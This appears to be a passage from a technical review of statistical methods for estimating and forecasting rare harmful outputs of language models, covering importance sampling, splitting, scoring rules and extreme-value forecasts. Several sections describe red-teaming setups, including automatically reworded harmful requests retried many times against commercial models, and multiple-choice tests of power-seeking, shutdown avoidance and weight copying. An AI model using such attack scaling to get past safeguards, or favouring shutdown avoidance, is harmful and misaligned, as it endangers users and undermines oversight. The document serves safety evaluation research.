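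Estimates can also agree because they share a bias. In the example with blunt and hedged answers, the lopsided proposal and the straight-line extrapolation both usually give about a tenth of the true value, because both rely on information about failures from the same less safe model. Agreement between a steered proposal and a splitting run is stronger evidence, because splitting samples only from the target model. But splitting also usually gives too low an estimate when it misses some failures, so both estimates can still be too low.

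A tester can check an estimate of r without a second estimation method. The target's probability of producing a specific text can be computed, and r is the sum of these probabilities over all harmful texts. The total for any set of distinct harmful outputs, however the tester found them, is therefore a lower bound on r, and an estimate below it must be wrong. The bound is usually far below r because a rare failure can be worded in a great many ways, but it can reveal a bad estimate in seconds.

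### Scores for rare-event estimates

Once researchers have a reference, they still have to choose how to score the errors, and different scores can rank the same methods in opposite orders. This can happen with the prompt that has blunt and hedged answers, where the true r is 10⁻⁴ and each run uses 500 outputs.

| Method | Runs returning zero | 95th-percentile log error | Mean squared relative error, true value | The same mean in a typical test of 100 runs |
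|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 95% | infinite | 20 | about 20 |
| Balanced proposal | 0% | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Lopsided proposal | 0% | about 1 | 1,620 | 0.81 |

By mean squared relative error, the lopsided proposal is 81 times worse than plain sampling. But in about 19 out of 20 tests, none of the 100 runs contains a hedged answer, and the measured error makes the proposal look 25 times better. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem. Their estimates for an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ varied widely and were mostly far too low, yet that event showed the largest improvement over plain sampling in squared relative error of all their events.

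The lopsided proposal scores about 1 on the 95th-percentile log error that they use instead. That roughly meets a target of being within a factor of ten, even though the proposal misses nine-tenths of the failures. The share of runs returning zero can't distinguish the two proposals, and the AUROC is unaffected by any error common to all the estimates.

A single estimate of zero makes an average of log errors infinite. Angell and colleagues raise every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ before they compare it with the reference. If the reference is 10⁻⁴, a zero counts as an error of two orders of magnitude, whereas with a floor of 10⁻⁹ it would count as five. Plain sampling returns zero far more often than importance sampling does, so the choice of floor partly determines how large the difference in error between the two methods looks.

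Parulekar and Liu argue for a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting their honest best estimate. Log error fails this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks r is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. The chance that the next output fails is the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the report with the lowest expected squared log error is 10⁻⁵, five times lower. Their rule for a true value r and an estimate r̂ is

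$$B(r,\hat r)=\int_{r}^{\hat r}(t-r)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\beta}\,dt$$

The exponent β (which they write as α) sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high, and above 1.5 the low one costs more. With β = 0 the rule is ordinary squared error, up to a factor of two. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Multiplying each loss by r^(β−2) makes the same relative error count about equally at 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻⁹. At β = 1.5, an error by a factor of k in either direction then costs approximately

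$$2\sqrt{k}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}-4$$

On the example above, the balanced proposal has an average loss of about 0.001 and the lopsided one about 3. With ε set to 3.5 × 10⁻¹², a value Parulekar and Liu use, plain sampling's loss is about 10,000, nearly all of it from estimates of zero. An estimate of zero adds about as much loss as one that is off by a factor of r/ε, so ε plays the same role as the floor in Angell and colleagues' comparison, and the evaluator still has to choose it. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the order of their two best methods hardly changed, but the losses of the methods that often return zero fell steeply as ε grew.

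The exponent β matters more, because changing it can reverse which method scores better. The paper's own method applies splitting to a model's internal activations, and the main competing method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. On the one-layer model, the splitting method had an average loss of 17 at β = 1.5, compared with 67 for the competing method. At β = 2, the losses were 670 and 8. Which method is better depends on which kind of error is worse for the developer, and the loss being proper doesn't settle that.

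### The methods side by side

The table covers methods that estimate r for a fixed prompt. Most of the gains are relative to plain sampling, which needs only the outputs. "Rarest probability checked" means the smallest probability at which someone compared the method with an independent reference.

| Method | Access needed | Rarest probability checked | Score | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
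| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | 10⁻⁴ | Average log ratio to a 10,000-output count | 10 to 20 times fewer outputs |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights, with training for each event | 10⁻⁹, for a single token | 95th-percentile log error | Median of 5,670 times less computation for single tokens between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷; 35 and 11 times for the rarest three-word events |
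| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations | 10⁻⁵, from 13 failures | Variance between runs | 2.16 times lower variance at the best setting |
| Markov chain (Dorman and Gillman) | Continuing partial outputs | 10⁻⁵; found nothing at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and below | Width of confidence intervals | Reaches scores orders of magnitude rarer; no single factor |
| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Logits of the target and a less safe copy | Order of prompts only, against 100,000 outputs each | AUROC | Up to 30 times fewer outputs |
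| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities of two versions of the model | A few in 100,000 | Share of estimates within a factor of three | About 4 times fewer judged outputs than importance sampling |

The gains are measured differently. Some count outputs, some count judged outputs, and the trained proposal's figure includes the resources used in training. ALE's gain is relative to importance sampling instead of plain sampling.

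The gain over plain sampling can also be large just because harmful outputs are rare. Plain sampling needs a number of outputs proportional to 1/r, so a proposal with a relative variance of 10 per output needs 1,000 times fewer outputs at r = 10⁻⁴ and ten million times fewer at r = 10⁻⁸, even though the proposal is equally good in both cases. Angell and colleagues could not have reported a gain in the thousands, because they measured theirs against a reference run of 10,000 outputs.

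The head-to-head tests don't settle the ranking either, because in each one the developers of one method also ran its rivals. In most of them, the rival method was untuned or did worse than in its own developers' tests. Reichherzer and colleagues did tune importance sampling, and it was more accurate than ALE on short expressions.

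## From single prompts to a distribution of prompts

The methods so far estimate r(x) for one prompt that the tester has picked. A released model receives millions of different prompts, and r(x) may be 10⁻¹² for one and 0.3 for the next. If we draw the prompt x at random from a distribution D, r(x) becomes a random quantity with its own average and spread. (From here on, r(x) again means the rate at which the judge flags outputs.)

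### The average and the share above a level

The average of r(x) over D is

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[r(x)\big]$$

A different claim concerns the share of prompts that are riskier than some level t:

$$S(t)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[r(x)>t\big]$$

Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful output to any prompt, while another always gives a harmful output to one prompt in 10,000 and never does to the rest. The average probability of a harmful output is 10⁻⁴ for both. The share of prompts for which this probability exceeds t = 10⁻³ is zero for the first model and 0.01% for the second. Anyone who finds one of the second model's bad prompts can get a harmful output from it every time.

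The average μ and the fraction S(t) of prompts with r(x) above t limit each other. Since r(x) is never negative, Markov's inequality gives S(t) ≤ μ/t, so an average below 10⁻⁶ means that r(x) exceeds 10⁻³ for at most 0.1% of prompts. Since r(x) is also never above 1, μ ≤ t + S(t). This second limit is much weaker. If r(x) exceeds 10⁻³ for 0.1% of prompts, the average could still be almost 0.2%.

### Many prompts or many outputs

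Suppose a tester draws m prompts from D and k outputs for each one, then reports the fraction of all mk outputs that fail. The variance of this estimate of μ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(r(x)\big)}{m}+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,(1-r(x))\big]}{mk}$$

The term on the left comes from the choice of prompts. Even if the tester knew r(x) exactly for all m prompts, another m prompts would have a different average. The term on the right is the noise from sampling a limited number of outputs. Increasing k or replacing plain sampling with a better method for each prompt, such as importance sampling, reduces only this noise.

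With a fixed total of B = mk outputs, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)+(k-1)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r(x)\big)}{B}$$

so k = 1 is always at least as good as any other choice. For example, suppose one prompt in 1,000 has r = 0.1 and the rest have r = 0, which makes the average 10⁻⁴. A million outputs then give these results:

| Prompts × outputs per prompt | Relative error of the average | Chance of drawing no risky prompt |
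|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 × 1 | 10% | practically zero |
| 10,000 × 100 | 33% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 100% | 37% |

If all prompts had the same r, the three designs would be equally accurate.

New prompts may cost more than new outputs, for instance if a person has to write them. The best number of outputs per prompt is then

$$k^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of an output}}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(x)(1-r(x))]}{\mathrm{Var}(r(x))}}$$

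In the example, if a prompt costs as much as 100 outputs, k\* is about 30.

### Ten million clean outputs

The choice of design also affects what a tester can conclude from a run with no failures. Suppose a tester samples 10 million outputs, either 10,000 from each of 1,000 prompts or one from each of 10 million prompts, and none is harmful.

If 1,000 prompts drawn from D each give 10,000 outputs without a failure, all of them very likely have r below 10⁻³, because a prompt with a higher r would almost certainly have failed at least once. By the exact form of the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of the prompts in D exceed that level, at 95% confidence. But those prompts might fail every time, so we can only conclude that the average r over D is below 0.3%.

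With 10 million prompts, the rule of three applies directly to the average and puts it below 3 × 10⁻⁷. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.03% of prompts exceed 10⁻³. These are the 95% bounds from both designs:

| Quantity | 1,000 prompts × 10,000 outputs | 10 million prompts × 1 output |
|---|---|---|
| Average of r | 0.3% | 0.00003% |
| Share of prompts with r above 10⁻² | 0.30% | 0.003% |
| Share above 10⁻³ | 0.30% | 0.03% |
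| Share above 10⁻⁴ | 0.47% | 0.30% |
| Share above 10⁻⁵ | 3.1% | 3.0% |

Fresh prompts give the smaller bound in every row. A run with no harmful outputs is weaker evidence when the outputs share prompts, because it is more likely to happen by chance. If one prompt in 1,000 always produced a harmful output, a sample of 1,000 prompts would miss all such prompts 37% of the time, however many outputs the tester drew from each. A sample of 10 million prompts would contain about 10,000 of them.

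These bounds hold only for prompts drawn independently from D. Ten million lightly edited copies of 1,000 prompts are closer to 1,000 independent prompts than to ten million. The bounds also don't cover attackers, who can choose prompts that D almost never produces.

### When to sample one prompt many times

When someone reports that a particular prompt produced a harmful output, a developer who wants to check a repair needs r(x) for that prompt, which the earlier methods estimate. Ten million clean outputs to other prompts are almost no help.

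Prompts can also be scarce. StrongREJECT has 313 requests. If we treat them as a sample from a larger population and all 313 are clean, up to 0.95% of the population could still fail, and drawing more outputs per request can't reduce this figure. But a tester may only want to know about these 313 requests. More outputs do reduce the error in that case, because the prompts aren't a sample. If 10,000 outputs to each request were all clean, the average r over the 313 would be below 10⁻⁶.

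Repeated sampling is also necessary for finding the riskiest prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has r = 0.1 and the rest have r = 10⁻⁵. A tester who sends a million prompts once each can expect about 110 failures, of which 100 come from risky prompts. Sampling each of these 110 prompts 200 more times takes only 22,000 outputs and easily separates the two kinds, since a risky prompt will fail about 20 times and an ordinary one almost never. However, the first pass finds only about a tenth of the 1,000 risky prompts in the sample.

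We can't estimate how r varies between prompts from one output per prompt. The number of failures depends only on the average of r, so it can't distinguish the two models at the start of this section. With two outputs per prompt, the fraction of prompts that fail both times estimates the average of r², and subtracting the square of the average of r gives an estimate of the variance.

### Risk under repeated attempts

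The spread of r matters when users retry. A prompt with failure rate r has a (1 − r)ᴺ chance of producing no failure in N attempts, so the share of prompts with no failure is the average of (1 − r)ᴺ over D. This average depends on the whole distribution of r, including the values near zero, which are hardest to observe.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that r follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to r^(α−1)(1 − r)^(β−1) for two positive parameters α and β. The average then has an exact formula:

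$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)^N\big]=\frac{\int_0^1 r^{\alpha-1}(1-r)^{\beta+N-1}\,dr}{\int_0^1 r^{\alpha-1}(1-r)^{\beta-1}\,dr}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the last fraction is close to N^(−α), so

$$\text{share of prompts with no failure}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

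The exponent depends only on α, which describes how many prompts have r near zero. After N attempts, the prompts without a failure are mostly those with r below about 1/N. Near zero, the Beta density is proportional to r^(α−1), so the share of prompts with r below 1/N is proportional to (1/N)^α. When α is small, many prompts are almost safe, so the share without a failure falls slowly as N grows.

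In Feng and colleagues' experiments, each attempt automatically rewords a harmful request before sending it to the model. So r is defined for each request and averages over the rewordings as well as the outputs, but the mathematics is the same. These are their fitted values for two of the rewording methods, A and B, against GPT-4.1-mini. The percentages under the law are calculated from those values.

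| Method | α | β | Requests failing at one attempt (law) | At 1,000 attempts (law) | At 1,000 attempts (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 90% | 93% |

Method A looks more dangerous on a single attempt, but method B overtook it by the fifteenth attempt in the experiments. If the law holds for that many attempts, method B needs about 930 attempts per request to succeed on 90% of requests, and method A needs about 270,000. The paper's claim that risk grows quickly when α is small contradicts its own formula, which implies that risk grows slowly.

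Retrying one request is also less likely to produce a failure than sending a new one each time. With method B, sending 20 random requests once each produces at least one failure 96% of the time, compared with 60% for sending a single random request 20 times. The second figure is lower because a user who happens to start with a nearly safe request keeps getting refusals.

### Tests of the Beta law

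Feng and colleagues tested 159 HarmBench requests on all 12 combinations of two target models, three rewording methods and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request as a reference. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts.

They fit α and β to the failure counts by maximum likelihood, which allows for the chance that a request with no failures in 100 attempts still has r above zero. Their preferred prediction uses the measured share of requests with no failure after n attempts and extends it with the fitted exponent:

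$$\text{share with no failure after }N\;\approx\;\text{share with no failure after }n\times\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

This was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract and results table give 1.66.) A simpler method, which treats each request's measured failure rate as its true r, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail. A request with r = 0.002 has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of failing at least once in 1,000.

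The preferred method's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the reference was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate. The Beta distribution passed their test of fit in nine combinations. In the others, too many requests had r very close to 0 or 1.

They also tested how to divide the attempts among requests. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.15 to 2.27 points whether they used 40, 80 or 159 requests. With about 800 attempts, making ten for each of 80 requests gave the lowest average error, 2.98 points, compared with about 3.4 for the other two splits. (The paper's table labels both totals as ten times larger than they are.) In a simulation with unlimited requests, about ten attempts per request gave the most precise estimate of α.

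These predictions go only ten times beyond the data, and the failures were common, with the fitted average of r ranging from 3% to 68%. If every request had an r of 10⁻⁴ or less, 100 attempts at each of 159 requests would produce fewer than two failures on average, far too few to fit α.

Some requests might have r exactly zero, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues add a separate group for such requests, so the share of requests with no failure levels off at that group's share as attempts increase. But 100 attempts can't distinguish r = 0 from r = 10⁻⁵, even though nearly every request with r = 10⁻⁵ will have failed at least once after a million attempts. Predicting the largest r among many prompts is a related problem that depends on the upper end of the distribution.

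### Random prompts to a deterministic model

For a model that always picks its top token, the average of r is the share of prompts that fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, studies this case for events so rare that plain sampling finds none.

Wu and Hilton defined eight prompt distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, random English words and random pieces of Python code. In each distribution, the tokens at different positions are independent, so the exact probability of any prompt is easy to compute. As in the previous section, each event was the model ranking one particular token first. They tested up to 256 such tokens for each distribution and model, and allowed every method about 65,536 model calls per token.

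Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts, weighting each sampled prompt by its probability under D divided by its probability under the altered distribution. One is the gradient-based method mentioned earlier, which treats each position separately and so can't favour combinations of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end of a prompt. The other does a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring prompts that give the target token a high logit.

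Activation extrapolation doesn't look for prompts that cause the event. Its main version has three steps:

1. Run 65,536 random prompts and record the model's final activations for each one, just before it computes the logits.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts. One is the component along a direction that pushes the model towards the target token, and the other is everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the fraction of them for which the target token ranks first.

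Sorting the first parts lets the method count without checking each pair. In the best case, where both parts contribute equally to the event, the method needs about 1/√p samples for an event of probability p, or about 32,000 when p is 10⁻⁹.

The third step assumes that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton rescale the activations to make the parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. With many more samples, the method improved but levelled off while still doing worse than importance sampling, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

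This table shows typical errors as factors, calculated from the squared log errors that the paper reports. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically off by a factor of five.

| Model | One fixed guess for all tokens | Activation extrapolation | Importance sampling, each position separately | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 12.7 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 13.7 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
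| 4 layers | 14.0 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The reported errors are smaller than a tester would see in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester with a new event wouldn't have. They made this adjustment because many of the raw estimates were zero.

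Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it finds a prompt that causes the event. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They also suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the prompts it finds, whereas training with extrapolation could reduce failures for which nobody has found a prompt.

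### Splitting on the model's activations

Parulekar and Liu use the same models and prompt distributions, with a scoring rule that needs no adjustment for estimates of zero. They replace the independence assumption with an explicit distribution fitted to the final activations. This distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve because real activations contain more extreme values. In their tuning runs, using a bell curve instead made the typical loss about five times higher.

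Their estimator then takes the splitting procedure that Webb and colleagues used on images and applies it to sets of activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The small random changes to the copies use the gradient of the fitted distribution, so the copies tend to stay near activations the model would plausibly produce.

Importance sampling often finds no prompt that causes the event and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting on activations is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from one token to the next. It sometimes severely underestimated the probability for the hexadecimal strings, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution.

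Splitting in this space may also reach extreme activations that no possible prompt would produce, in which case the estimate includes events that can't happen. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Neither paper tests a model with more than four layers or a failure longer than one token, and a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

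### A prompt distribution for a black-box model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's responses and can evaluate whole outputs. It measures runaway outputs of at least 20,000 tokens and outputs that consist almost entirely of repetition. Both waste computing resources, and both have a natural score, which is length for the first and degree of repetition for the second.

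Splitting works best when the tester can make small changes to an input, which is difficult with text. RareTrap therefore starts from 200 numbers drawn from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space where a small open model, the surrogate, represents its tokens. The nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt. A small change in the 200 numbers usually changes only some of the tokens, and the bell curve and the formula together define an exact probability distribution over prompts. The formula does not ensure that the tokens form sentences.

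RareTrap then applies the same splitting procedure to the 200 numbers, using 1,000 prompts per round and keeping the 100 with the highest scores. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts reach the target score, RareTrap skips the splitting and reports the plain fraction of prompts that reach it.

With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of a runaway output among ten open models ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past the limit on all 200 prompts. The estimates for two commercial models were 0.013 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high setting. The commercial models used their providers' default random sampling, so their figures estimate the average of r over the prompts. The open models used greedy decoding, so their figures estimate the share of prompts that fail.

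Most of these events are common enough for plain sampling. Splitting does help with the Claude estimate, which took 3,700 evaluations, because the same number of plain samples would contain only about 1.2 failures on average. In each of four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover.

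The results for commercial models also depend on safety filters and hidden reasoning. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the original random prompts. By the fourth level of splitting, the blocked share had fallen to about 30%, because blocked prompts don't produce long outputs. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen no answer.

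The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. The probability of extreme repetition for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.05 with one surrogate and 0.0009 with another. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of a runaway output was 0.55 when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.009 with Qwen3-0.6B. Each surrogate defines a different D, and so a different quantity, which means the figures can differ without either being wrong. The researchers use the results to compare models on the same prompts, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

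To estimate how often a model gives harmful outputs in deployment, a developer would have to replace the artificial prompts with ones that resemble real traffic. RareTrap can't use a log of user messages directly, because it needs a formula for turning random numbers into prompts and a way to make small changes to those prompts without leaving the distribution.

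## Forecasting rare failures before deployment

After 1,000 prompts without a harmful output, the bounds in the previous section still allow an average failure rate of 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict the risk instead of bounding it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate r(x) for every prompt in a small evaluation set, measure how fast the highest values rise as the prompts that produce them get rarer, and extend that trend to the number of prompts expected after release. Their method assumes that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution D.

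### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose the released model will receive n prompts x₁, …, xₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the largest r(x) among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts in D with r(x) above a chosen threshold τ, written S(τ) in the previous section.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − ∏(1 − r(xᵢ)).

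The tester can forecast all three from one curve, Q(n), the value of r that one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast of the worst-query risk is Q(n), though the true worst of n prompts is random and exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time. For the behaviour frequency, the tester finds the n at which Q(n) equals τ and reports 1/n. For the aggregate risk, the tester simulates n prompts by picking random points on the curve, using measured values for common prompts and the forecast for rarer ones.

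### Extending a line through ten scores

An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts shows the curve only up to about n = 1,000. To go further, Jones and colleagues convert every r(x) into a score,

$$\psi(x)=-\ln\big(-\ln r(x)\big)$$

which rises with r. It is −2.2 at r = 10⁻⁴ and 0.37 at r = 0.5, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. A trend in ψ can therefore continue indefinitely without predicting a probability above 1.

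Their Gumbel-tail method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set the share to 1/n:

$$-\ln n=a\,\psi_n+b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

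The published version has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which looks like a sign error because it doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula as derived here.

For example, suppose that 1% of prompts have r above 10⁻⁴ and 0.1% have r above 10⁻³. As prompts become ten times rarer, −log₁₀ r falls from 4 to 3. Equal steps in ψ correspond to equal ratios of −log₁₀ r, so a straight line means that each further tenfold step in rarity multiplies −log₁₀ r by 3/4 again.

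| Rarity of the prompt | −log₁₀ r | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.53 | 29% |

The formula with the wrong sign would give 97% for the first row, where the measured value is 0.01%.

On this line, r reaches 50% for about one prompt in 100 billion, so that is the behaviour frequency at τ = 0.5. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst has a failure probability of about 2%, but the riskiest 1% together give a 42% chance of at least one harmful output. Jones and colleagues also found in their tests that this aggregate risk could be high when no single prompt had a high r.

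Averaged over the prompts that might arrive, the aggregate risk is exactly 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, where μ is the average of r over D. A tester who can measure μ by sending many fresh prompts once each doesn't need the line to forecast this risk. The line is more useful for the other two measures, which depend on individual prompts.

### Why the tail might be a straight line

The argument for a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, covers the maximum of more and more independent draws. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. Roughly speaking, Fréchet arises from tails that fall off slowly, Weibull from tails with a hard upper limit, and Gumbel from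 many of the tails in between. For a Gumbel variable with location m and scale β, the chance of exceeding a high value z is

$$1-e^{-e^{-(z-m)/\beta}}\approx e^{-(z-m)/\beta}$$

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in z.

The theorem doesn't determine which family applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with training. As developers use more computation to train a model, its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text) falls as a power of the computation. Searching through more prompts for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln r for the riskiest prompt might fall as a power of n. In the example it falls as n to the power −0.125. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but whether to trust the line depends on how well it forecasts.

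Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the logarithm of the share is not a straight line if the scores follow a bell curve, a lognormal or Pareto distribution, or any distribution with an upper limit. For a bell curve, the bend is slight over a short distance, so a forecast may be accurate for ten times as many prompts but badly wrong for a million times as many.

A rare kind of prompt can cause a larger forecasting error. Suppose the prompts in the example follow the line perfectly, except that one in 20,000 is written in an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts is about 2%. But those 100,000 prompts will almost certainly include at least one, so the true worst-query risk is at least 50%.

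A slope fitted to ten points is also typically off by around 40%, even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the example, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 changes from 2.1% to 4.6% if ψ rises 40% faster, or to 0.75% if it rises 40% slower. The behaviour frequency at τ = 0.5 changes much more, from one prompt in 100 billion to one in 500 million with the faster rise, or one in 20 quadrillion with the slower one. Jones and colleagues give no error bars for their forecasts and list them as future work.

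### Tests on requests for dangerous information

The main tests used 19 requests for information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each request, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues then split these prompts into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024.

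Estimating r by sampling would have taken too much compute at this scale, so most tests used a stand-in that takes a single pass of the model. One stand-in was the probability that the model writes one fixed harmful sentence, and another was the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. The second represents a case where the user can write the beginning of the model's answer. A baseline method fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set instead of a line to the top ten.

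The table gives the average log error, in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Stand-in for r | Line through the top ten | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts used 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts to make predictions for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the baseline's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72% accuracy figure, the other 28% were off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on the deployment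 size.

The baseline did worst on behaviour frequency because a small error in r causes a large error in frequency. In the example, r rises only from 2.1% to 5.4% as prompts become ten times rarer, so a method that underestimates r by a factor of 2.6 underestimates the frequency by a factor of ten. Averaging the line's forecasts over many random evaluation sets cut its error from 0.8 to 0.4, but a developer with only one evaluation set can't average this way.

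The aggregate-risk forecasts covered deployments of up to 500,000 prompts. Only 100,000 prompts existed for each request, so the larger deployments reused prompts, which slightly understates the true risk.

The probability of one fixed sentence can be far lower than r. In this report's opening example, the probability of any harmful output was 500 times that of one particular harmful output. The fixed sentence would still rank prompts correctly if this ratio were the same for every prompt, but the ratio probably varies. Angell and colleagues name the hand-written target text as the main limitation of this work.

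Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and counted an output as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere, so a refusal that warned against the substance by name could count as a failure. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 when the highest r in the evaluation set was used as the forecast. When r stayed below 0.5 in evaluation but exceeded it in deployment, their method predicted this 75% of the time.

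These errors are small partly because the failures were common. The smallest nonzero estimate from 100 outputs is 1%, and chance can produce a false tail of high-risk prompts. Suppose all 1,000 prompts in an evaluation set have r = 0.1%, and the tester draws 100 outputs for each. About 90 prompts will show one failure and four or five will show two, so the ten highest estimates will be 1% and 2%. A line fitted through them predicts even riskier prompts in deployment, although there are none.

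### Power-seeking answers and red teaming

The same method applies to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine. They combined these with 107 two-option questions, 41 about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere. Here r(x) is the probability that the model being tested picks the bad option, and a single forward pass gives its exact value.

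For individual questions, the worst-query forecast had an average log error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the harder cases, where no system prompt in the evaluation set made the bad option more likely than the good one, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. For forecasts of the share of system prompts that make the model favour the bad option, the errors were 1.05 and 4.1. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged over random groups of ten questions. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

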